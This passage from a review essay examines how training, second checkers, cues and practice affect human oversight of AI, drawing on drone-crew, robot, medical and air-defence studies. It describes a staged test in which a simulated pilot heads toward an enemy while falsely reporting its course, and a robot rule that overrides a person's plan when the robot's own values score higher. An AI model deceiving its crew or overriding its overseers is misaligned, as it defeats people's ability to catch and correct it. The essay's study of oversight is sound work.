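| Pilot does not understand | It kept asking for information it had already received | Repeat the information until it understood |
| Pilot misapplies a message | It used the wrong speed and altitude for the target | Keep correcting it |
| Hijacking | It flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting the right course | Notice, and alert an intelligence contact |
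| Lost flight data | The photographer, or in another mission the pilot, lost the flight display | Get the figures from a colleague's screen |
| Broken link | The photographer could not write to the pilot | Send messages through the navigator |
| Power failure | The crew's screens went dark one after another | Recognise that everyone was affected and agree on settings early |

The crews had ten minutes to deal with the hijacking and five and a half to seven minutes for each of the others. They also faced one mixed failure, which the researchers left out of the analysis.

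In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, crews with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control group did, but no more equipment failures. They also volunteered more information than either of the other groups and photographed targets more efficiently than the control group. Crews with calibration training did not perform significantly better than the control group on any of these measures. Johnson and colleagues had wrongly expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures.

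Coordination training probably made one routine faster without adding any others. The crews had practised giving prompt, repeated information, which a pilot that has misunderstood a message needs, but they had not practised sending a message by a different route, which a broken link requires. Crews do practise this rerouting in perturbation training, and Johnson and colleagues suggest combining the methods in future work.

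Calibration training did affect trust. After the fifth mission, crews that received it agreed more strongly than the other crews with the statement "I trusted the pilot", and their answers had hardly changed since the first mission. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence.

Johnson and colleagues interpret the steady answers as a sign that the crews had realistic expectations. But trust is calibrated only if it matches how reliable the machine is, and by then the pilot had misunderstood messages, flown at the wrong height and headed for the enemy while reporting otherwise. A crew that still trusted it may have been well prepared or too forgiving. To find out which, the researchers would have had to see whether these crews checked the pilot more closely on the tasks where it was weak. *Understanding the role of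 trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), an earlier experiment with a hidden human pilot, found that low-performing crews had less trust and that trust fell over time. Falling trust can be a sensible response to a machine that performs badly, so a course that prevents the fall does not necessarily improve judgement.

It is also unclear how long the benefit of coordination training lasts. In *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, an earlier conference paper by Johnson, Demir and colleagues, the crews' extra sharing of information appeared to diminish over time. The later article found that the gap between the groups did not change significantly from mission to mission. Neither result is firm, because each group had only ten crews.

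Of all the experiments with this task, this one comes closest to testing control, because success meant correcting a failing machine before time ran out. The hijacking is especially relevant because the crew had to notice that the aircraft's movements contradicted the pilot's messages. However, the researchers recorded only whether a crew had overcome each failure, so a crew that noticed the hijacking at once but reported it too late counted the same as one that never noticed it. Crew members also couldn't take over the aircraft. They could only repeat themselves, raise the alarm or give up. An analyst who can refuse a recommendation has a choice that these crews lacked, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust may be worth more where such a choice exists.

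### Swapping roles with a robot

In the drone experiments, only the people were supposed to learn. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, designed a method in which the robot learns too. They adapted the form of cross-training in which colleagues swap jobs. In their task, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next.

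The robot represents the task with two sets of numbers. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the workbench will change from arrangement *s* to arrangement *s*′ when the robot takes action *a*. Because the uncertainty comes from what the person does next, *T* is the robot's model of its partner. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in arrangement *s*. Training proceeds as follows:

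1. The designer supplies starting values for *T* and *R*, and the robot calculates the plan with the highest expected total value.
2. Person and robot do the task in their normal roles. The robot records what the person does and updates *T*.
3. They swap. The person drills, and the robot places screws by drawing from the probabilities in *T*, which imitates the way the person placed them.
4. For each drilling action the person chose, the robot adds a fixed amount to *R*, so that it values that action more highly.
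5. The robot recalculates its plan, and they begin another round.

Suppose the designer starts the robot with four imaginary observations, two of a person placing the left screw next and two of the right. If the real person then places the right screw next all six times, the robot's estimate for "right" rises from 50 to 80 per cent, because 8 of the 10 observations are now "right". Nikolaidis and Shah measure the robot's remaining uncertainty by its entropy, which falls in this example from 1 bit to about 0.72.

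An experiment with 36 people from MIT compared two ways of training a robot. One group rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, a familiar method in machine learning. The other group swapped roles with the robot. In both groups, the robot began with a plan that contradicted the participant's stated preference. Participants trained in a virtual workshop and then worked with a real industrial robot called Abbie.

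After cross-training, Abbie's plan matched 96 per cent of the drilling actions that participants wanted, compared with 75 per cent after training by ratings. Agreement with "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8. The researchers measured teamwork on the real robot among the 20 people who liked to place one screw while Abbie drilled another. Those who had cross-trained moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2, and spent 7.2 seconds waiting for it, compared with 10.2. The paper gives the reduction in waiting as 41 per cent, but these averages make it 29 per cent. (The group that used ratings waited 41 per cent longer.)

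The gain may have come from the cross-training group teaching the robot better, rather than from swapping roles. A demonstration shows the robot exactly what to do, whereas a bad rating only rules something out. The group's sessions also ran slightly longer. The experiment cannot separate the effects of what the robot learned about the people from those of what the people learned about the robot.

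This matters for control because Abbie learned what each person wanted, whether or not it was wise. Almost any order works for three screws, but an analyst who habitually skipped the list of protected sites could use the same method to train a machine to skip it too, and the two would then work together smoothly. The 96 per cent figure describes agreement between the robot's plan and people's wishes. Nobody tested whether participants could predict what Abbie would do when its plan differed from what they wanted.

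The entropy measure might also be used to detect human errors as they happen, as Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) discuss in *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*. After the last round, the robot's uncertainty was significantly different for people who had changed their preferred order during cross-training. Such a signal would help the machine monitor the person, but human control also needs a signal that warns the person when the machine has changed.

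### Practising under changing conditions

Role swapping becomes impractical when jobs differ greatly. *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* (Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah, 2017) therefore uses practice with variations of a task. In its simulation, a person and a robot try to put out five house fires, each choosing one to fight at each step. Wind spreads the flames, and dry conditions make houses burn down sooner.

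The robot learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ) for each joint action, which estimates the total reward if the fires are in state *s*, the person does *a*ₕ and the robot does *a*ᵣ. Its learning method, AdaPT, keeps a separate set of values for each kind of weather the team has practised. When the weather is new, the robot uses the stored sets instead of learning from scratch.

The person and the robot take turns speaking first. On its turn, the robot compares its best joint plan with the average result it predicts if the person chooses freely. If the plan is better by more than a set margin, the robot suggests an action for each of them. Otherwise it announces only its own. When the person proposes a plan, she keeps control of her own action, and the robot accepts its part unless it has calculated a response that is better by more than a second margin. Suppose that margin is 2 and she wants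 them both to fight the third fire. If the robot values her plan at −60 and going to a different fire at −55, it will go to the different fire.

This rule makes sense in a game where the score includes everything that matters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also ran the system with simulated partners, and when the partner acted at random, giving the robot more influence led to equal or better results on eight of ten tasks. But a commander could not accept the same rule for an armed robot, because its values might leave out what made her object.

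In the main experiment, 36 people each trained with a simulated robot for six rounds. One group practised in calm, windy and dry conditions with a robot that used AdaPT. A second group practised in the same conditions with a robot that used an ordinary learning method, which kept only one set of values. The third group used the ordinary robot too, but practised only in calm weather. All three groups then faced three new tests: calm weather with a different starting pattern of fires, very dry weather with a little wind, and strong wind with slight dryness.

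On the very dry test, the AdaPT teams did significantly better than the teams that had practised only in calm weather. They also scored higher on the windy test, though not significantly, and did no worse on the calm one. On the calm and windy tests, they beat the teams that had the same varied practice but an ordinary robot, so people evidently could not make up for a robot that learned badly.

The experiment gives weaker support for varied practice itself. The AdaPT teams differed from the calm-weather teams in both their practice and their robot's learning method, and either could explain the result. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not report a comparison between the two groups with the ordinary robot, which would separate these explanations.

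Another 12 people trained in the simulation and then worked with a real PR2 robot that talked to them. They did at least as well as those who stayed in the simulation, which is encouraging for training crews without using real equipment. But an experimenter corrected speech-recognition errors by hand, so these teams did not have to cope with a robot that misheard them.

The researchers also counted how often people accepted the robot's suggestions, and took more acceptance as a sign of agreement. That count is a poor measure of human control unless we also know how many of the suggestions were wrong.

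### Language models as teammates

A language model can join a crew without the message templates that the software pilot needed. *NestRL* (2026), which studies how to train agents to adapt to partners who are also adapting, also tests OpenAI's GPT-6.1 in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The model chooses from a few skills, such as picking up an ingredient, chopping, delivering a dish or waiting. Before each new episode in a round, it receives a summary of the earlier episodes, including when each player chopped, plated and delivered. It can therefore adjust to a partner within minutes, without retraining.

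Its partners in this test were also programs, which make it possible to repeat a game under identical conditions. But the software pilot did very well with simple programs and very badly with students, which is a reason to repeat such tests with people. A person may get tired, misread a message or gradually stop checking a partner that is usually right, and a test with artificial partners cannot show whether that person would still catch its mistakes.

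Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, doubt that better information about a machine is enough for good teamwork in complicated situations. People may have too many options and too much to read, and then hand the machine both the work and their sense of responsibility. Chiou and Lee want to evaluate a machine's "responsivity", its ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They propose five criteria: whether the machine has the resources for its task and reports when it does not, whether it anticipates its partner's needs, whether the division of work is clear, whether it understands the context, and whether it puts shared goals first.

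On the last criterion, Chiou and Lee would have the machine favour shared goals, such as the commander's, when they conflict with those of the person beside it. If the commander wants a fast tempo and the analyst wants another minute with the images, a machine that scores well on this criterion might press her to hurry. It would be responsive to the organisation but would reduce her control. The criteria are preliminary. The team had sorted 2,981 article titles, marked 315 as highly relevant and planned a study with human participants to validate the measure.

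Their search covered the qualities of machines, not the training of people. On training, Johnson and colleagues noted in 2021 that little research had examined communication, coordination and trust in crews of people and machines, so a reviewer then would have had few results to combine. The pooled results for all-human crews are much stronger, but they may not apply to these mixed crews.

### Whether "teammate" is the right word

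Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI a teammate and prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances". He argues that these names make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control. They also leave designers free to provide help in ways no human colleague would.

The National Academies committee that defended the term "team" requires a team's members to be interdependent. A soldier relies on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but does not form a team with them. People who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. To count as a member, an AI system must also have some autonomy. The committee adds that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. It denies that "team" implies equal authority or responsibility, and notes general agreement in the field that a human should be in charge.

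The word "teammate" seems to have shaped the experiments. The Arizona researchers deliberately made their artificial pilot a peer, with its own seat and controls, rather than a machine under a human supervisor. This was good for studying communication, but nobody else could fly the aircraft, so the researchers could not find out when people would override the pilot. An experimenter who thought of the pilot as an appliance would probably have included an off switch and counted how often people used it.

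Another experiment in the 2016 report by Cooke and colleagues shows that people can behave differently when told that a teammate is a machine. Every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the crews that theirs was synthetic. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions than the other crews did, which the researchers interpret as a greater need for control. In later missions they also praised the pilot more and reported less workload, and they liked working with it more. Coordination did not differ significantly between the two groups.

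The labels in that study were "synthetic" and human, not "tool" and "teammate", so it cannot settle the dispute, but it suggests an experiment that might. Experimenters could give two groups the same AI system, call it a "tool" in one group and a "teammate" in the other, stage the same failures and count how often each group corrects it. Until someone does this, a headquarters can use "team" to describe how people and software share work, as long as its orders state plainly who may stop the software.

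### What the experiments did and did not test

The main experiments recorded little about whether people noticed the machine's failures, could override it or could predict what it would do.

| Experiment | Noticing or correcting failures | Overriding the machine | Predicting the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeese and colleagues (2018) | Measured responses to surprises in the mission, not to pilot errors | Not possible | Not reported |
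| Johnson and colleagues | Measured failures overcome, without separating noticing from correcting | Not possible | Not reported |
| Nikolaidis and Shah | Not reported | Not reported | Compared the robot's plan with what people wanted |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Not reported | People could reject suggestions, but the robot could also reject theirs | Not reported |

The other results concern scores, efficiency, communication and trust, which may all improve while people become worse at catching errors. For example, a crew that trusts its pilot and rarely interrupts it will often be faster, even if it catches fewer of the pilot's errors.

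The samples were also too small to detect moderate improvements in control. If training raised the share of crews that caught the hijacking from 50 to 70 per cent, an experimenter would need about 90 crews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Johnson and colleagues had ten, which was enough for the medium-sized average effects they had planned for. Staging many failures for each crew would help, but people who expect a failure every few minutes are more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift.

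Most participants in these experiments came from universities and had nothing at stake. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, covers a more realistic setting, a 2020 US Army experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado. Crews operated manned vehicles together with armed unmanned ones in live-fire gunnery and training exercises, while the researchers assessed performance and trust. Soldiers have experience that students lack, but safety rules limit which failures researchers can stage with live ammunition.

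Training in the laboratory was short, and the tests followed almost immediately. Johnson and colleagues describe their effects as lasting, but their final mission ended only about four hours after the training did. An analyst might meet her first serious failure six months after a course. *Out of sync* (2026), which covers five weeks with an agentic AI teammate, is closer to the timescale on which people form habits. The robot studies tested transfer better, since Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their teams in new weather and both studies moved people from a simulation to a real machine.

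Almost none of this work tested what happens when the machine changes after the training. Johnson and colleagues point out that their scripted pilot, unlike some real systems, did not learn over time. The firefighting robot did learn between rounds, practising up to 200,000 simulated steps in less than a minute while its human partner filled in a questionnaire, so it could behave differently in the next round. The researchers measured how well the pair scored afterwards, but not whether the human partner noticed the change.

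An experiment on AI updates could borrow the design of perturbation training. One group of crews would train with a single version of an AI system, and another would train for the same time with three versions that make different mistakes. Both groups would then work with a fourth version that neither had seen. The researchers would stage both failures that the old versions shared and new ones, and record when each crew first became suspicious, what it checked and whether it intervened in time. If varied practice helped, the crews that trained with three versions should catch more of the new failures without rejecting more of the system's correct work. A second test a few months later, after another update, would show how often the crews need to retrain.

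## Whether training stops people accepting wrong AI advice

An analyst who reviews recommendations all day may never see her software fail in an obvious way. When it recommends the wrong building as a target, she has to notice the mistake. If she follows the software instead of checking, she shows automation bias, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s. She makes an error of commission if she approves the building although a report on her desk mentions families inside. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a rocket launcher because the software did not flag it.

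*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured both errors in 80 students who flew a simple flight simulation. Over eight short flights, the students had to press a button in response to each of 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. These students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges were always right. On average, they still overlooked 2.4 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid overlooked an average of 0.2 of the same six events.

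Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A headquarters that tracked only the total would see that the aid helped, but not that its staff had begun to miss things they used to notice.

A headquarters could add a second person to check the AI's advice, have its staff practise on cases where the AI fails, or teach them about AI. Experimenters have tested all three, and the results differed for the two errors.

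### A second person who checks

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The task was the same flight simulation, again with six missed events and six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same display and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

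The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54 per cent. If two people judged independently at that rate and either could stop the action, they would follow only 29 per cent of the wrong instructions (0.54 squared), so the second person would prevent almost half of these errors.

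Mosier and colleagues (2001) ran a parallel study with professional pilots and found that their crews also showed automation bias. But the study had no comparable group of pilots flying alone, as Skitka points out, so it cannot show whether the second pilot reduced the bias.

One possible explanation is that people make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The co-pilots also had other work, and they looked at the same screen as the pilots.

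Many two-person approvals work in much the same way. A second officer signs after the first, having seen the same map and score, so her signature probably adds little protection. Her check would be more independent if she saw the images and unit reports before the software's score, and wrote down her answer before hearing her colleague's. Skitka's pairs did not follow this procedure, so their results are not evidence against it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly treats the timing of independent judgements as something the designers of a human-AI team must decide. However, the procedure would double the review work, so a headquarters that needed three reviewers for 40 recommendations an hour would need six.

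A second AI system would be cheaper, but it can mislead people when it agrees with the first system's wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. When a team's first answer was right, AI advice led it to a wrong one 1.7 per cent of the time. This rose to more than 10 per cent when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

Making reviewers accountable may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

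### Practice with the machine's failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, a decision aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled eleven faults correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed the last.

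| Failure in the test | Students who had only the warning | Students who had practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First fault without an alarm | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second fault without an alarm | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

Practice with missed alarms taught students to watch for them, but not to doubt the aid's diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful while the aid reported nothing. A course for the analyst would therefore need to include examples of both buildings that the software wrongly recommends and launchers that it fails to flag.

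After one real failure, the students who had only been warned caught up with those who had practised, so the practice helped mainly with the first failure. That is still a large benefit in a headquarters, where the first failure may kill someone. However, the students were tested on the same day as the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Only 23 students remained in the analysis.

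More checking helps but does not guarantee a correct decision. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. But one in five of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A headquarters that records which evidence its reviewers open will identify those who skip a check, but not those who look at the evidence and still accept the AI's wrong advice.

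### Knowledge about AI

The simplest training is to tell people about the problem. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka and colleagues gave one group the usual instruction that they could verify what the aid told them. That group followed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. A second group, told that they must verify, followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group was also taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. Neither the stricter instruction nor the teaching reduced errors of omission, and adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages did not reduce either kind of error.

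A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. That is right if "prevent" means eliminate, but a reduction of a third would still be worthwhile, particularly when it takes only a few minutes of explanation.

General knowledge of AI has a less straightforward effect. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of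 the time, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle of the range and 16 per cent for those at the top.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident, and that those who know more see its limits. If so, a short course could bring a sceptical analyst to the level of knowledge at which people trust AI most readily. But their measure combines changes of answer after right and wrong advice, so knowledgeable people would also appear less credulous if they ignored good advice more often. The study also compares different people, so it cannot show how a course would affect any one of them.

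Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier scenarios, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for other differences. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way, while this information hardly affected the civilians.

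The comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The cadets had passed a selective admission process, took the survey three years later than the civilians, and were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. Neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it is unclear why the cadets followed it less often. The design also could not measure errors of omission.

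Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and infer that training people not to accept wrong advice may not stop them rejecting right advice. The inference is plausible, but the figure looks too high because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. If so, a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected the advice. Each cadet completed five of the easier scenarios, and about four in nine came with AI advice, which makes 524 trials, very close to the 516 in the analysis.

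In both aircraft experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. This may partly explain why they followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students (54 per cent) or Bahner's (74 per cent). The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but asking the analyst for her own view first would be easy to test.

### Trained physicians and faulty advice

The most direct recent evidence comes from a medical study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians,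 the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those with faulty advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with faulty advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of physicians in both groups chose to consult the recommendations.

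The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those. A 20-hour course is also much longer than most organisations would give their staff, so the result is a serious warning to any headquarters that plans to rely on AI literacy.

All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than with none. To measure the value of the course, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

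Skill at the task itself seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
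|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a supervisor who checked only ordinary cases would see no reason to prefer the experts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also linked more training to less automation bias, with odds about 90 per cent lower at the higher of two levels of training. Twenty residents are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

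People can accept AI advice even when they distrust it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A course that measures success by asking people how much they trust the machine, as some of the drone experiments did, could miss that they still accept its wrong advice.

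### Prompts at the moment of decision

Because people forget what they learn in courses, some researchers try to help at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They too diagnosed six cases with optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from other families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

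The result is encouraging, but it concerns mistakes that researchers had inserted into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make it too and show a green light. *AI, Take the Wheel* suggests that people would then be harder to correct. The trial also tested the two cues together, so either might account for the benefit.

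Other designs force people to think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several such prompts for people who review AI-written plans and drafts. It counts both missed errors and unnecessary corrections of sound work. This is good practice because a prompt that made people reject everything would score well on missed errors alone. Participants generally judged drafts with errors less accurately than sound ones, and few of the differences in over-reliance between prompts were statistically significant.

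Showing more evidence can even make reviewers worse at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants were given AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. The richest display made them agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 77.4 per cent of the right advice, up from 67.8 per cent with the plainest display, but overrode only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice, down from 43.8 per cent. The analyst still needs sources as well as a score to make an informed choice, but the headquarters would have to test whether she uses them to find mistakes.

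Medical writers have begun to combine these ideas. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians assess the patient before they see the AI's advice, train on simulations with deliberately wrong advice, and pause when the advice conflicts with what they find at the bedside. The experiments on practice and first judgements suggest this combination is sensible, but no trial has yet tested the three measures together.

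### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Review can lower accuracy even when the reviewer catches many errors, because she also rejects some good advice. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that she catches and *w* the share of right ones that she wrongly rejects. If catching an error always puts it right, her review improves on the AI's accuracy only when

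*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

A person improves on an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time only if she is more than three times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 for an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the ratio was about 1.4 with the plainest display and 1.6 with the richest. If every override of wrong advice produced a right answer, people and AI together were right about 62 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 75 per cent for the AI alone.

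This is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), summarising these results, reports that combinations of people and AI tended to lose performance when the task was to make a decision and gain it when the task was to create content. They usually outperformed both partners when people were the better decision-makers, and fell short of the AI when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

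Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a version that AI agents keep up to date. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Still, both sets of papers indicate that adding a person to a good AI system does not reliably make its decisions more accurate.

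One reason is that people and AI often find the same questions hard, so a reviewer may have no better answer with which to correct the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. On the 76 that the model got wrong, unaided people were right only 19.3 per cent of the time. Showing them the model's two best answers helped significantly on the questions it had got right, but not on those it had got wrong. In medicine, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model working alone outscored physicians, including those who could consult it.

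The analyst still should not simply approve everything, because some of her errors do more harm than others. If approving a wrong target does ten times as much harm as refusing a right one, the ratio has to exceed only 1.9, instead of 19, for reviewing a system that is 95 per cent accurate to be worthwhile. She may also have information the software lacks, such as the report about the families next door. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison was exploratory and does not establish the cause. It suggests asking the analyst to check what the software cannot detect, and relying on her less to judge again whether a shape in an image is a launcher. Someone also has to be accountable for the strike, however accurate the software is.

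Better software also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. At 40 recommendations an hour, software that is right 99 per cent of the time produces one wrong recommendation every two and a half hours. At 99.9 per cent it produces one every 25 hours, so an analyst could work three shifts without seeing one. She would have little chance to learn what an error looks like, and her superiors could not tell whether she would recognise one. A headquarters could address both problems by putting known wrong recommendations into her queue, provided that any she approves can never reach a firing unit.

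### Keeping the skill to check

If experience protects people from wrong advice, a tool that takes away their practice will gradually make them worse at catching its mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. After its introduction, the rate was 22.4 per cent in examinations done without the AI.

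A fall of six percentage points within months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study was observational. It compared two periods and had no group of doctors who kept working without AI. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. A randomised trial could give some doctors regular sessions without AI and test everyone unaided a year later.

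There is less evidence about reasoning than about spotting things in images. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a 2026 review, describes fears that trainees will stop forming their own diagnoses, but the warnings it cites come largely from opinion articles and surveys. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results do not show how working with AI affects skill in the long run, since most experiments end within hours.

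Regular practice without AI is worthwhile however fast skills decline. A headquarters whose software or network fails needs people who can still find a launcher in an image. It also needs to know how good its analysts are unaided, or it cannot judge whether their review adds anything. Practising on archived cases with known answers avoids the risk of practising on live ones, where a doctor who switches off a useful AI may miss a growth in a real patient. No study yet shows how often people need such sessions, but a headquarters could start with monthly sessions and lengthen the interval only while unaided scores do not fall.

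New staff are a different problem, because an analyst who has always worked with AI has no earlier skill to preserve. Bahner's students spent a four-hour first session learning to find and manage faults by hand before they used the decision aid, and most still followed its wrong diagnosis. An analyst who starts with the software on her first day would have even less manual skill to draw on when checking its advice.

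## How Patriot and Aegis crews were trained and organised

Since the 1980s, the US Army and Navy have operated air defence systems that can find a target, classify it and fire at it without a person's command. The Army's Patriot is a land-based radar and missile battery. The Navy's Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Crews of both have shot down aircraft they should have protected or left alone. The inquiries that followed describe how trained people act in combat when they have a minute or so to catch a mistake, which no laboratory can reproduce.

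### What the systems automate

Patriot and Aegis do much the same things, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a comparison from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Function | Patriot | Aegis | What the crew still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None automated | Manual identification | Manual identification | Judges each radar track from its position, speed, signals and emissions |
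| Labelling tracks | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrines | Decides which labelled tracks to engage |
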